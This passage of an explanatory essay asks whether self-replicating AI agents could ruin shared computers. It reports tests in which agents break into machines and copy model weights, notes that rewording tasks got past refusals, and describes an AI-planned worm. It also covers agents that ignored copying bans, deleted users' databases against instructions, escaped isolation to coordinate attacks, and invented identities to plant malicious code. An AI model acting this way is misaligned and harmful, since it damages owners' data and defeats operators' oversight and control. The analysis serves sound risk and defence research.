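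Claude Sonnet 4 used resources sparingly under normal instructions, but it started copies in every trial when told not to. An agent that shows restraint in normal use may still ignore a ban, at least when the ban makes its job impossible. A limit enforced by the cluster itself, such as a cap on processes, would apply whether or not the model chose to obey the ban.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first test in which agents had to break into a second machine before copying themselves there. Each target ran a web application with one deliberate, easily exploited flaw and no defences, and stored the login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them. The prompt named the target but didn't describe the flaw. A run succeeded if the copied model answered a request.

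Claude and GPT models cannot read their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so the researchers had those agents install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The success rate for Claude Opus rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs the model refused, which were 4 of 40 for Opus 4.6 and 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4.

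The stages at which runs failed show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

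Opus 4 already broke into every target. The later Opus models did better because they could install a large model on an unfamiliar computer, which many engineers do legitimately. The targets were too easy to show whether the later models had also become better at breaking in.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, so their copies could continue the attack. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. Longer chains succeeded less often, with Qwen3.5-122B producing a working copy in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

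Refusals were an unplanned obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs against the third set of targets, and a copy is as likely to refuse as the original. But the refusals were inconsistent, rewording the task could prevent them, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

A copy's 119 gigabytes of weights would also fill most of the memory on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, leaving too little for a second copy and perhaps too little for the owner's work. Unlike the Morris worm, such an agent could not run dozens of copies of itself on one machine. The harm would be a shortage of memory, which deleting the copy would fix.

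Outside experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the model weights were so large that copying them would be easy to notice on a monitored company network. One called the agent "more a worm with a planner attached" than anything new in kind, and another was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Air and colleagues answer that companies with their own GPUs routinely move large models around, so a transfer of that size may not stand out. Both views could be right about different networks, but the servers that could run a copy tend to be in places where such transfers are normal.

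### The simulated 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The simulator used the measured copying times and success rates, and assumed that every copy would make more copies and that the supply of targets was unlimited. Palisade called the result an upper limit. In reality, the agent would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs, and hardened defences would stop most attempts.

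A simple calculation comes close to the figure. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues measured, there are 16 rounds in 12 hours. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of agents is then (1 + p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Agents after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13,300 |
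| 33% | GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B | 96 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 16 |
| 6% | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |

The result depends heavily on the success rate, and 81% is too high for most of the copies because Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in at most 19% of attempts. If one Opus agent kept attacking with an 81% success rate while its Qwen copies succeeded 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. Reaching 13,000 would require copies as capable as Opus, so either someone would have to steal its weights or every copy would have to keep using Anthropic's service without being cut off.

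At 19% every 45 minutes, a copy produces another about every four hours, so its basic reproduction number would fall below 1 if defenders removed copies in less than four hours on average. At 81%, they would have less than an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A company should notice an agent occupying its GPUs sooner than that, but it would need to do so within hours.

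The supply of hosts may matter more than any of this. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers, but they did not test this. With only 200 such servers, growth would follow a logistic curve, as Code Red's did, and level off long before 13,000.

### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that ran a freely available AI model on the machines it had taken over and used it to plan a separate attack for each new target (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The worm could also spread through machines without a GPU, because copies that could run the model planned attacks for those that could not.

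*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of running the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Windows and Linux computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, because it could read the published warnings.

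A single patch kept Slammer out, but it would not stop a worm that can look for other flaws. However, the network in Toronto was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that ordinary measures still work against such a worm, including patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords.

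Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, since the victims pay for the computing. They add that AI companies' refusals and usage limits don't affect a worm that uses none of their services. Both points are sound, but the worm is vulnerable because its copies on small devices depend on the machines that run the model. If the worm overloaded those machines, or their owners disconnected them, the remaining copies would have no model to plan their next step. An attacker who wanted the worm to last would therefore have a reason to use the GPUs lightly.

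### Whether language models can evolve

Copies of a weights file are identical, as Witty's copies were, so a model that spreads by copying its weights cannot evolve restraint or any other trait. Hintze (2026) makes this point in *Self-Replicating Language Models* and tests other ways a language model might reproduce, mostly with tiny models.

In the first, a model produced a string of text that was both a program and training data. A sandbox ran the program, which trained a new model to produce the same string. Mistakes in the output served as mutations. The simplest version had 1,791 characters, and about 70% of its offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in that version was fatal, because nearly any change broke the program.

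Hintze then gave a deliberately poor copier a set of settings that could change without breaking it. In a population of 100 with a fixed computing budget for each member, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. In an earlier population, the models that copied themselves fastest had the best chance of becoming parents, whether or not their copies worked. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring was very fast, and it supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later, although it still had plenty of computing power.

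The amount of computing the models used also depended on the selection criteria. In a lineage selected partly for low computing use, the computing needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In a lineage selected only for skill at a simple game, a mutation doubled the computing needed to make a copy, and the mutation persisted. Restraint evolved where using less was an advantage, as it had in Kerr's viruses.

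In another set of experiments, copies inherited the weights themselves, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it. Twelve populations survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, after which they made perfect copies and stopped evolving. When Hintze stopped exact copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

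He also tried training a new model on the output of a real one with 600 million parameters. After two days on a powerful GPU, the new model had about a third of the original's above-chance ability. Large models are therefore unlikely to evolve this way soon.

Agents defined by text files seem better suited to evolution than weights, though Hintze did not test them. Their files are easy to copy, the agents rewrite them as they work, and an altered sentence rarely stops an agent from running. If such agents ever copied themselves in large numbers, files that led to more copying would become more common, and instructions that did not help with copying might gradually disappear. In one of Hintze's lineages, 26 of 100 facts that the models carried but did not need had changed after 300 steps. An instruction to leave other people's files alone could also be lost unless agents that broke it were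 removed sooner.

### Deletions by agents that were not copying

So far, the agents known to have destroyed people's data did so with ordinary commands while carrying out assigned tasks. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

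The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files to Google's Gemini command-line agent. According to his analysis, the agent tried to create a folder, did not detect that this had failed, and then tried to move his files into it one by one. Because the folder did not exist, Windows renamed each file to the folder's name, so each one overwrote the last. The Stoned virus damaged disks through a similar unchecked assumption.

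In late 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity programming tool reported that an agent had erased his whole D: drive, bypassing the recycle bin, after he asked it to clear a project's temporary files. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses, said a coding agent had deleted his live database while removing duplicate cloud resources. The same command deleted the automatic backups. Amazon still had a copy he could not see, and restored it about a day later.

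These accounts come from the owners, so they are good evidence of what was lost but less reliable about why the agent acted as it did. As at Maersk, recovery depended on a copy that the damage had not reached. Grigorev could not use his own backups because the command that deleted the database also deleted them.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes damage of this sort. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and a command line. One agent, asked to protect a secret in an email it could not delete, disabled its own email program. The message was still on the mail server, so this did not protect the secret. Others answered short-lived requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping. Two agents exchanged messages for days, each responding to the other, much as the two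 machines in the TFTP fault did. These cases show that an agent can use up or disable what it depends on without copying itself, but they do not show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

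The figure of 700 counts the agents that joined in, not copies made by one agent. If the messages drew them in, the case is closest to the third kind of copying, in which text spreads between agents that are already running. But it is only weak evidence of that, because agents with the same model and the same task might have reached the same plan separately. The incident does show that a large group of agents can act together without any of them replicating, and that agents can interact even when they are supposed to be separate.

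Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that a malicious package the model Mythos 5 had published in the Python registry ran on 15 systems. This would count as replication only if the installed copies had published or installed others, as Shai-Hulud's did. The number of systems does not establish that, because 15 downloads of a single package would produce the same count.

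## The Sorcerer's Apprentice as a comparison

After the break-ins of July 2026, some writers compared AI agents to the enchanted broom in the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story that had already given the TFTP fault its name. The story is nearly 1,900 years old, and its versions end with different numbers of brooms, which affects how well it fits self-copying programs.

### Three versions of the story

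Lucian told the oldest known version of the story in the second century, in a satire on people who enjoy lies (*The Works of Lucian of Samosata*). Its narrator, Eucrates, tries to convince a sceptical visitor that magic works. As a young man in Egypt, Eucrates travelled with a magician named Pancrates, who could dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, say a spell and send it to fetch water. A second spell turned it back into wood. Pancrates refused to teach him the magic, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the first spell, which was three syllables long.

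The next day, while Pancrates was at the market, Eucrates tried the spell on a pestle. It brought him a pitcher of water. He told it to stop, but it kept fetching water until the house was full. He cut it in two with an axe, and then both halves fetched water. Pancrates came back, turned them into wood and left Eucrates for good. Eucrates says he could still start a pestle, but it would flood the house because he never learned how to turn it back.

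In 1797 Goethe turned the story into a poem, *Der Zauberlehrling*. Goethe's apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the broom. In the German, he orders water to pour into the bath without giving an amount. Richard Stokes's English translation has the water "fill the bath", which suggests a limit. The apprentice splits the broom with a hatchet, which leaves him with two brooms. When the old sorcerer returns, he sends both to the corner with a single command.

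Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. It added that he falls asleep while the broom works and that his axe produces far more than two brooms. Rushkoff (1998), in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, remembered "hundreds of tiny pieces", each of which became a broom.

The number of brooms determines how much time the apprentice has left. Suppose a house floods after 240 pails of water and each broom brings one pail a minute. One broom would flood the house in four hours. If the apprentice chops it up after an hour, 180 pails remain. Two brooms would bring those in 90 minutes, and 200 brooms would take less than a minute.

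### Testing the story on real programs

Four elements of the story are useful for comparing it with real outbreaks:

- The apprentice has a start command but no stop command.
- The task has no stated limit.
- An attempt to stop the broom multiplies it.
- A master can end the trouble.

Few real cases have all four.

| Case | Stop command | Limit on the task | Did a remedy add to the trouble? | Who ended it |
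|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC worm | A special packet | A set number of machines | Slightly, because a restarted machine crashed again | Its two authors |
| Morris worm | None | None on spread, and a faulty check for extra copies | No, but overloading delayed the remedy | Administrators at many sites |
| TFTP bug | None needed, since it ended with the transfer | The length of the file | Yes, each early retry added a copy | Engineers who changed the rules |
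| Welchia | None known | None on copies | Yes, the worm was itself the remedy | Staff at each site |

The TFTP bug suits its name because it grew by addition, as the brooms do. In all three versions of the story, the brooms multiply only when somebody cuts one up. Each stroke that splits one broom adds one more, so ten strokes would turn one broom into 11, while ten doublings would turn one self-copying program into 1,024.

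Welchia's author was trying to remove another worm, Blaster, so a closer comparison than the axe would be an apprentice who enchants a second broom to chase the first. A worm in May 2026 deleted a victim's files when the victim cancelled a stolen token, so the attempt to stop it did harm without producing any copies.

Goethe's apprentice had forgotten the word he needed to stop the broom, whereas Andy Sudduth had useful instructions for stopping the Morris worm but could not get them through the overloaded network in time.

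### Wiener's reading

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), used the story at least twice and left out the axe both times. For him, the danger was that a machine would carry out a request before people could see that they had asked for the wrong thing.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) first considers the problem of speed. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, so they must be able to stop it and also find out in time that they should. Wiener compared people who find out too late to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. In Wiener's telling, the apprentice has nearly drowned when the master returns, and might already have drowned if he had needed to search the master's books for the right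 spell.

Wiener's second example is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A 2015 commentary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine identifies speed as the most basic reason Wiener gave for technology going wrong.

The story illustrates this point only partly. Goethe's apprentice sees the water rising and knows he should stop the broom, but he doesn't have the word to stop it. The factory owner could stop production at any time but doesn't know that he should. Mickey is more like the factory owner during his nap, because he can't see that anything is wrong while he sleeps.

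Wiener also expected automatic machines to be as literal-minded as magic. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Similarly, a machine set to win a war game might win by the rules but exterminate its own side, unless its programmers had defined victory to include survival.

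Overproduction is a different danger from runaway copying. A factory that makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell will have about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months, even though bottles don't copy themselves. The remedies also differ, because a limit on each worker's output doesn't limit the number of workers. If the apprentice had asked for exactly ten pails, a broom that followed the order literally would have stopped after ten. But if the broom were then chopped into 200 brooms that each followed the same order, they would bring 2,000. The PARC worm had a problem of this kind when a disconnected cable turned one worm into two full-sized ones.

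Wiener wrote about machines that reproduce themselves, but Penguin Random House's summary of *God & Golem, Inc.* lists them as a separate topic.

The broom is also not quite as literal-minded as Wiener suggested. A machine that did exactly what people asked would obey a clear order to stop, but Lucian's pestle ignores one. It responds only to the right formula, much as the PARC worm responded only to its special packet.

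Wiener wanted people to be able to check a machine's progress and take over before it finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car that had no handle for taking control. He accepted that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, help against dangers people already understand, but he thought they were of little use against dangers nobody has recognised. The ARPANET failure of 1980 supports his view, because the designers' limit on new updates did not apply to old ones.

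### Where the comparison fails

The flood damages the house but not the brooms, which don't need a dry floor. The river never runs out, so they could keep carrying water after the apprentice had drowned. The story therefore doesn't show whether replicators can ruin the environment they depend on, as the soil bacteria did when their own acid killed them. For that, each new broom would have to be made from the timbers of the house, until the house collapsed on them all. Unlike the brooms, real programs could not run for long without the people who maintain their machines.

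The brooms do not evolve either, because each piece does exactly what the whole broom did. If some were better at dodging the axe, those would survive the apprentice's attacks and could pass on their advantage if they copied themselves. The philosopher Maarten Boudry retells the story in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026) and adds what he calls Darwin's "more terrifying twist", that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce. He thinks AI is still a long way from evolving like this. He also treats the story as an early worry about self-replicating machinery, though the brooms never copy themselves.

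The story's ending depends on the sorcerer, who was away while the water rose and whose command works however many brooms there are. The PARC researchers were nearly in that position, but the ARPANET engineers had to send their repair through the failed network, and a copy of Maersk's directory survived because of a lucky power cut. To do what the sorcerer does, an operator needs a backup the copies cannot touch or a connection to the machines that they cannot block, and usually has to arrange this beforehand.

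Wiener called the sorcerer's return a deus ex machina. Lucian's version ends less comfortingly because Pancrates leaves. Eucrates still knows how to start a pestle, but nobody is left to stop it, so he can avoid another flood only by never using the spell.

### Uses of the story in 2026

Harry McCracken applied the film to AI agents in Fast Company Middle East's *With AI, we're all the sorcerer's apprentice* (August 2026). The AI Security Institute had just reported that two models had tried to put malicious code into other people's open-source projects while trying to solve a hacking challenge. One method was to invent online identities to deceive a project maintainer. The institute had lowered the models' safeguards for its tests, but other incidents that summer were unintended.

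McCracken compares Mickey's first broom to an agent, and Mickey's nap to his own habit of leaving coding agents to work overnight. He suggests that OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by watching its model more closely. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a commentary by the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Goethe's poem captures the current state of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It reports that OpenAI's agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them.

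Those six days support Wiener's point about information. OpenAI was running the agents, so it could presumably have stopped them sooner if it had known what they were doing. The episode is weaker support for a comparison with copying. The Foundation for American Innovation retells the scene with the axe, but it describes no incident in which trying to stop agents produced more of them.

People disagreed about whether the models were disobedient. McCracken quotes Eric Wallace, an OpenAI security researcher, as saying that frontier models "really like to cheat", and Steve Stone of the security company SentinelOne as saying of the model that "it did what it was supposed to do". McCracken leans towards Stone and suggests that such models may be too crude to know better, like brooms that keep carrying water after it has stopped making sense. Stone's remark is close to Wiener's warning about literal-minded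 machines, but these models, unlike the brooms, found methods that nobody had described to them. Wiener gave a separate warning about capable machines in 1960. He compared them to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and doubted that a servant could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

McCracken cannot reconcile the sorcerer's rescue with AI in 2026. He argues that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are not sorcerers, because they have failed to control their own models, and that governments are even less likely to help. His argument is too gloomy about models that run only on their makers' computers, because the makers can switch them off. It applies better to models that anyone can download and run.

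Sceptics had used the story against such fears before 2026. The introduction to an essay by Pinker lists the Sorcerer's Apprentice among recurring fears, along with Frankenstein, the Y2K bug and grey goo. The list is a fair warning that people listen to frightening stories whether or not they are true. But it mixes fiction with technical problems, and each technical problem has to be judged on its own evidence. At least one fault that engineers named after the story actually occurred.

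## Whether replicating agents could destroy the computers they share

For self-replicating agents to destroy the computers they share, five things would have to be true:

1. A replicator gets loose and reaches a large share of the machines.
2. Its copying harms those machines, by design or by error.
3. The harm comes too late to slow the spread.
4. The machines are alike enough, and connected enough, that few escape.
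5. People cannot restore machines faster than they lose them.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. How strictly each premise has to hold depends on the outcome. An outbreak can stop work for a week while leaving most of the world's computers untouched, but permanent loss of the computing base would leave very few computers working.

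### Whether agents will escape human control over copying

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who retold the Sorcerer's Apprentice in 2026, doubts that the first premise is close to coming true, and he makes his full case in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich distinguish domesticated AI systems from feral ones. People choose which domesticated systems to copy, and they pick obedient and helpful ones. Feral systems would reproduce without supervision, and those that spread best would become the most common.

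Boudry thinks AI has always been domesticated, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly writes new versions of a coding agent. He regards this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions are used to produce new ones.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it typically favours selfish ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce agents that deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and adds that many developers make different systems, and competition decides which traits become common. Boudry replies that this competition is not blind, because customers and regulators want systems that do as they are told.

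The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels accept the distinction but think breeding offers less protection than Boudry thinks it does. According to Boudry, they argue that farmers bred animals and crops for traits, such as the taste of milk, that didn't affect whether people could control them. But developers breed AI for intelligence, and people control animals because people are more intelligent. Anyone can also copy and alter an openly released model, and some people will pick models that are good at attacking computers or evading filters.

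Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, as the variety of dogs shows. He adds that chess programs now far outplay people and are no harder to control. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, however skilled it is. His point about breeders is better, but it offers little reassurance if one of them breeds a model for attack and then releases it.

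The first premise holds if self-replicating agents are released even once, and Boudry thinks such a release is plausible at some point, through accident or malice. He would probably ban these agents outright. He disagrees with the others about how close such a release is and how much damage it would cause.

### Selection after a release

If copies multiplied outside human control and passed on their differences, selection would favour those that spread fastest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) mathematically models what happens when people can restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. In the model, strong enough control makes alignment the more successful trait even if it would otherwise be a disadvantage. But a system might only appear aligned to the people checking it, or might copy itself through channels they do not control.

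How often people check and block copies can determine whether careless agents spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless type of agent makes 10% more copies per generation than a restrained type. If people block one careless copy in five, the ratio of careless to restrained agents falls by 12% each generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). If they block one in 20, the ratio rises by 4.5% each generation (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045). If they block none, the ratio is about 117 times higher after 50 generations.

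Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Such selection might not take long. At one generation every 45 minutes to four hours, roughly the range suggested by Palisade Research's tests, 1,000 generations would take one to six months. However, selection would have to act on the agents' text files, since copied weights do not vary.

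Müller and his colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to remove replicating agents would favour the ones best at avoiding removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and expects an arms race that neither side wins. He points out that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a real catastrophe, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

Both observations are some evidence against total destruction but little evidence against heavy losses. The Slammer worm had almost finished spreading before defenders blocked it, although it could infect only a small part of the internet. The myxoma virus did not wipe out Australia's rabbits, but it killed most of those it infected.

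### The "AI weeds" forecast

In 2018 the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks included a scenario in which programs spread out of control without anyone intending harm. Joelle Jenny, the former diplomat who wrote the scenario, explained it in the Forum's *AI weeds*. Developers would gradually give useful programs more freedom, letting them work across many systems, hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move around and change their own code. Copies that varied would then start to evolve. Like weeds, they would take up more and more memory and bandwidth, and people would not be able to root them out. Jenny thought this would badly disrupt the internet but not end the world.

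No such population is known to have appeared by late 2026. Agents do have some of the necessary abilities, since they now write code, work across many systems and have copied themselves in tests. But developers have had little reason to let them copy themselves freely or hide from antivirus software, two freedoms that Jenny thought inevitable. An agent that needs more copies of a service can request them from its cluster, and the owner can cap the number. A useful program doesn't need to hide from antivirus software because the owner can set the software to allow it.

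The npm flood of 2025 looked most like Jenny's forecast, but people seem to have run the script themselves, and nothing evolved. She wrote that "we may be only steps away" but gave no date, so the forecast has not clearly failed. It was one of ten warnings in the report, and she gave it no probability.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the harm

Copying always uses some resources, but not always enough to matter. The program ANIMAL copied itself into every directory on a large system and was mostly harmless. A capable agent might also limit its copying because it foresees that ruining its hosts would stop its work. Whether that would protect the machines depends on whether one agent makes the decisions or many copies decide separately, and on whether any copy has a fault it can't detect.

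Suppose 100 copies share some computers, and each can take one more unit of computing power. A copy that takes the extra unit gains 1 in value, but the whole group loses a total of 3 through slower work, with the loss spread evenly among the copies.

**One coordinated agent** that controlled all the copies would take into account the harm to every copy. Taking an extra unit would leave it 2 worse off overall, so it would not take it. It would also have good reason to look after its machines for as long as it needed them. That reason disappears if the agent can finish its task before the damage matters, or if it values the task more than continuing to run. Coordination can also fail, as it did in the PARC worm.

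**Many competing copies** would each gain 1 by taking a unit and lose only 0.03 as their share of the harm, so each would do better by taking one whatever the others did. But if all 100 did so, each would end up 2 worse off. Even copies that predicted this exactly would gain nothing by holding back alone. Copies of the same model might do somewhat better than unrelated agents, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. One copy could therefore take its own restraint as a sign that the others would hold back too. This becomes less reliable as the copies acquire different notes, tasks and owners. A limit enforced by the operating system, like the write protection in Tierra, would work whether or not the copies made the same choices.

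A copy with a fault it cannot detect would expect no harm, so it would have no reason to hold back. A fault can get past several checks, as one did in a file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024. The file, which didn't copy itself, listed suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's security program on Windows computers to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition listed 21 pieces of information for this kind of check, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. A separate program for checking new files had approved this one because it was also written as if there would be 21 items.

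A more intelligent checker would have made the same mistake if it had trusted the same definition. Identical copies of an agent that checked one another's work would have a similar weakness, because they might all overlook the same errors. An outside monitor with its own information, such as the PARC worm watcher, would have a better chance of catching them.

### Harm that comes too late to slow the spread

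Accidental harm often comes too early to satisfy the third premise, as it did with the corrupted PARC worm. Early harm also alerts people, as it did at Lehigh. The people who wrote Witty and CIH could choose when the damage happened, but accidental damage would come late only by luck.

A replicator with a fault that appears only under rare conditions could still spread widely before anyone, including its author, saw a problem. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company sent out its first file of this type on March 5 and three more in April, and all four worked. The mismatch went unnoticed for 19 weeks after the first file.

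Harm can also grow with the number of copies, as the acid did in the bacterial experiments. If each copy used 1% of a shared database's capacity, ten copies would cause no trouble and 100 would bring it to a halt. But if the copies needed the database to spread, its slowdown would slow their spread, as congestion did with Slammer. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold when the damage is delayed or affects something the copies do not use to spread.

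### Machines that share the same flaw

Security specialists call a large population of machines running the same software a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft had created a dangerous monoculture. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that spare computers protect against random faults, but that only using different kinds of system protects against an attack that can reach all the computers.

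A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer lost his job at the consulting company @stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why common products suffer more from viruses and worms. They are more attractive targets, and an attempt to infect another machine is more likely to succeed. The second reason follows from the arithmetic of epidemics. Take a worm that attacks random addresses and has an R0 of 6 when every machine runs the same system. If the machines are split equally among several systems and the worm can attack only one of them, most of its attempts fail:

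| Number of systems | R0 | Share of the target system's machines infected | Share of all machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 94% | 47% |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.6 | Almost none | Almost none |

An organisation would have difficulty running ten different operating systems. Bradner (2004), a network specialist, called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant" because an organisation could hardly find more than three for its personal computers.

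The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed the 2003 report but later described three flaws in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. Second, diversity is expensive because staff have to learn to secure several systems. Third, two or three systems add very little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in a living population.

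His last point is too strong for the worm in the table, since having two systems instead of one would save half the machines. It is more accurate for an attacker that can break into either one. This matters for AI agents because the Toronto worm could attack several kinds of system. An organisation with three systems might only give such a worm three sets of flaws to try.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), from a workshop for the US Air Force, reports that experts can set up identical machines more carefully, which protects against attacks that exploit bad configuration. But attacks on flaws in the software itself do more damage when machines are identical. As a compromise, the workshop recommended using the same software everywhere and having each computer randomly rearrange the software's layout in memory, as Windows Vista had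 begun to do. An attack written for one layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over.

If only one attempt in 256 found the right arrangement (an invented figure), a worm's R0 would fall from 10 to about 0.04 and the worm would die out. But each of the other 255 attempts might crash something, so this defence replaces break-ins with interruptions. That is worthwhile when the alternative is permanent loss, but it suits a system that must never stop poorly.

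CrowdStrike's file shows how much one fault can do to similar machines without any copying. The file was available for 78 minutes, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That averages about 109,000 devices a minute, more than researchers recorded Slammer infecting in its entire first half hour. The file could affect devices this quickly because customers had already given CrowdStrike's program access to the most protected part of Windows. A worm would have to break in, unless it took over a similar update service.

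Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program, so that a bad new version would not reach all their machines at once. The faulty file got past this protection because it counted as data rather than a new version of the program. CrowdStrike now sends such files to small groups of machines first and lets customers decide when to accept them.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during the 78 minutes. The effects were still severe, because large organisations use CrowdStrike on machines that run important services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* lists 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed ones, cancelled surgeries and disruption at emergency call centres. A replicator could also stop a great deal of work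 without reaching most computers.

### Restoring machines faster than they fail

CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike acknowledged in *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that some kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start each of these machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

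Disk encryption made this harder. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that staff needed a key to unlock each encrypted disk, and some organisations had trouble getting their keys. Some administrators said online that they had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed.

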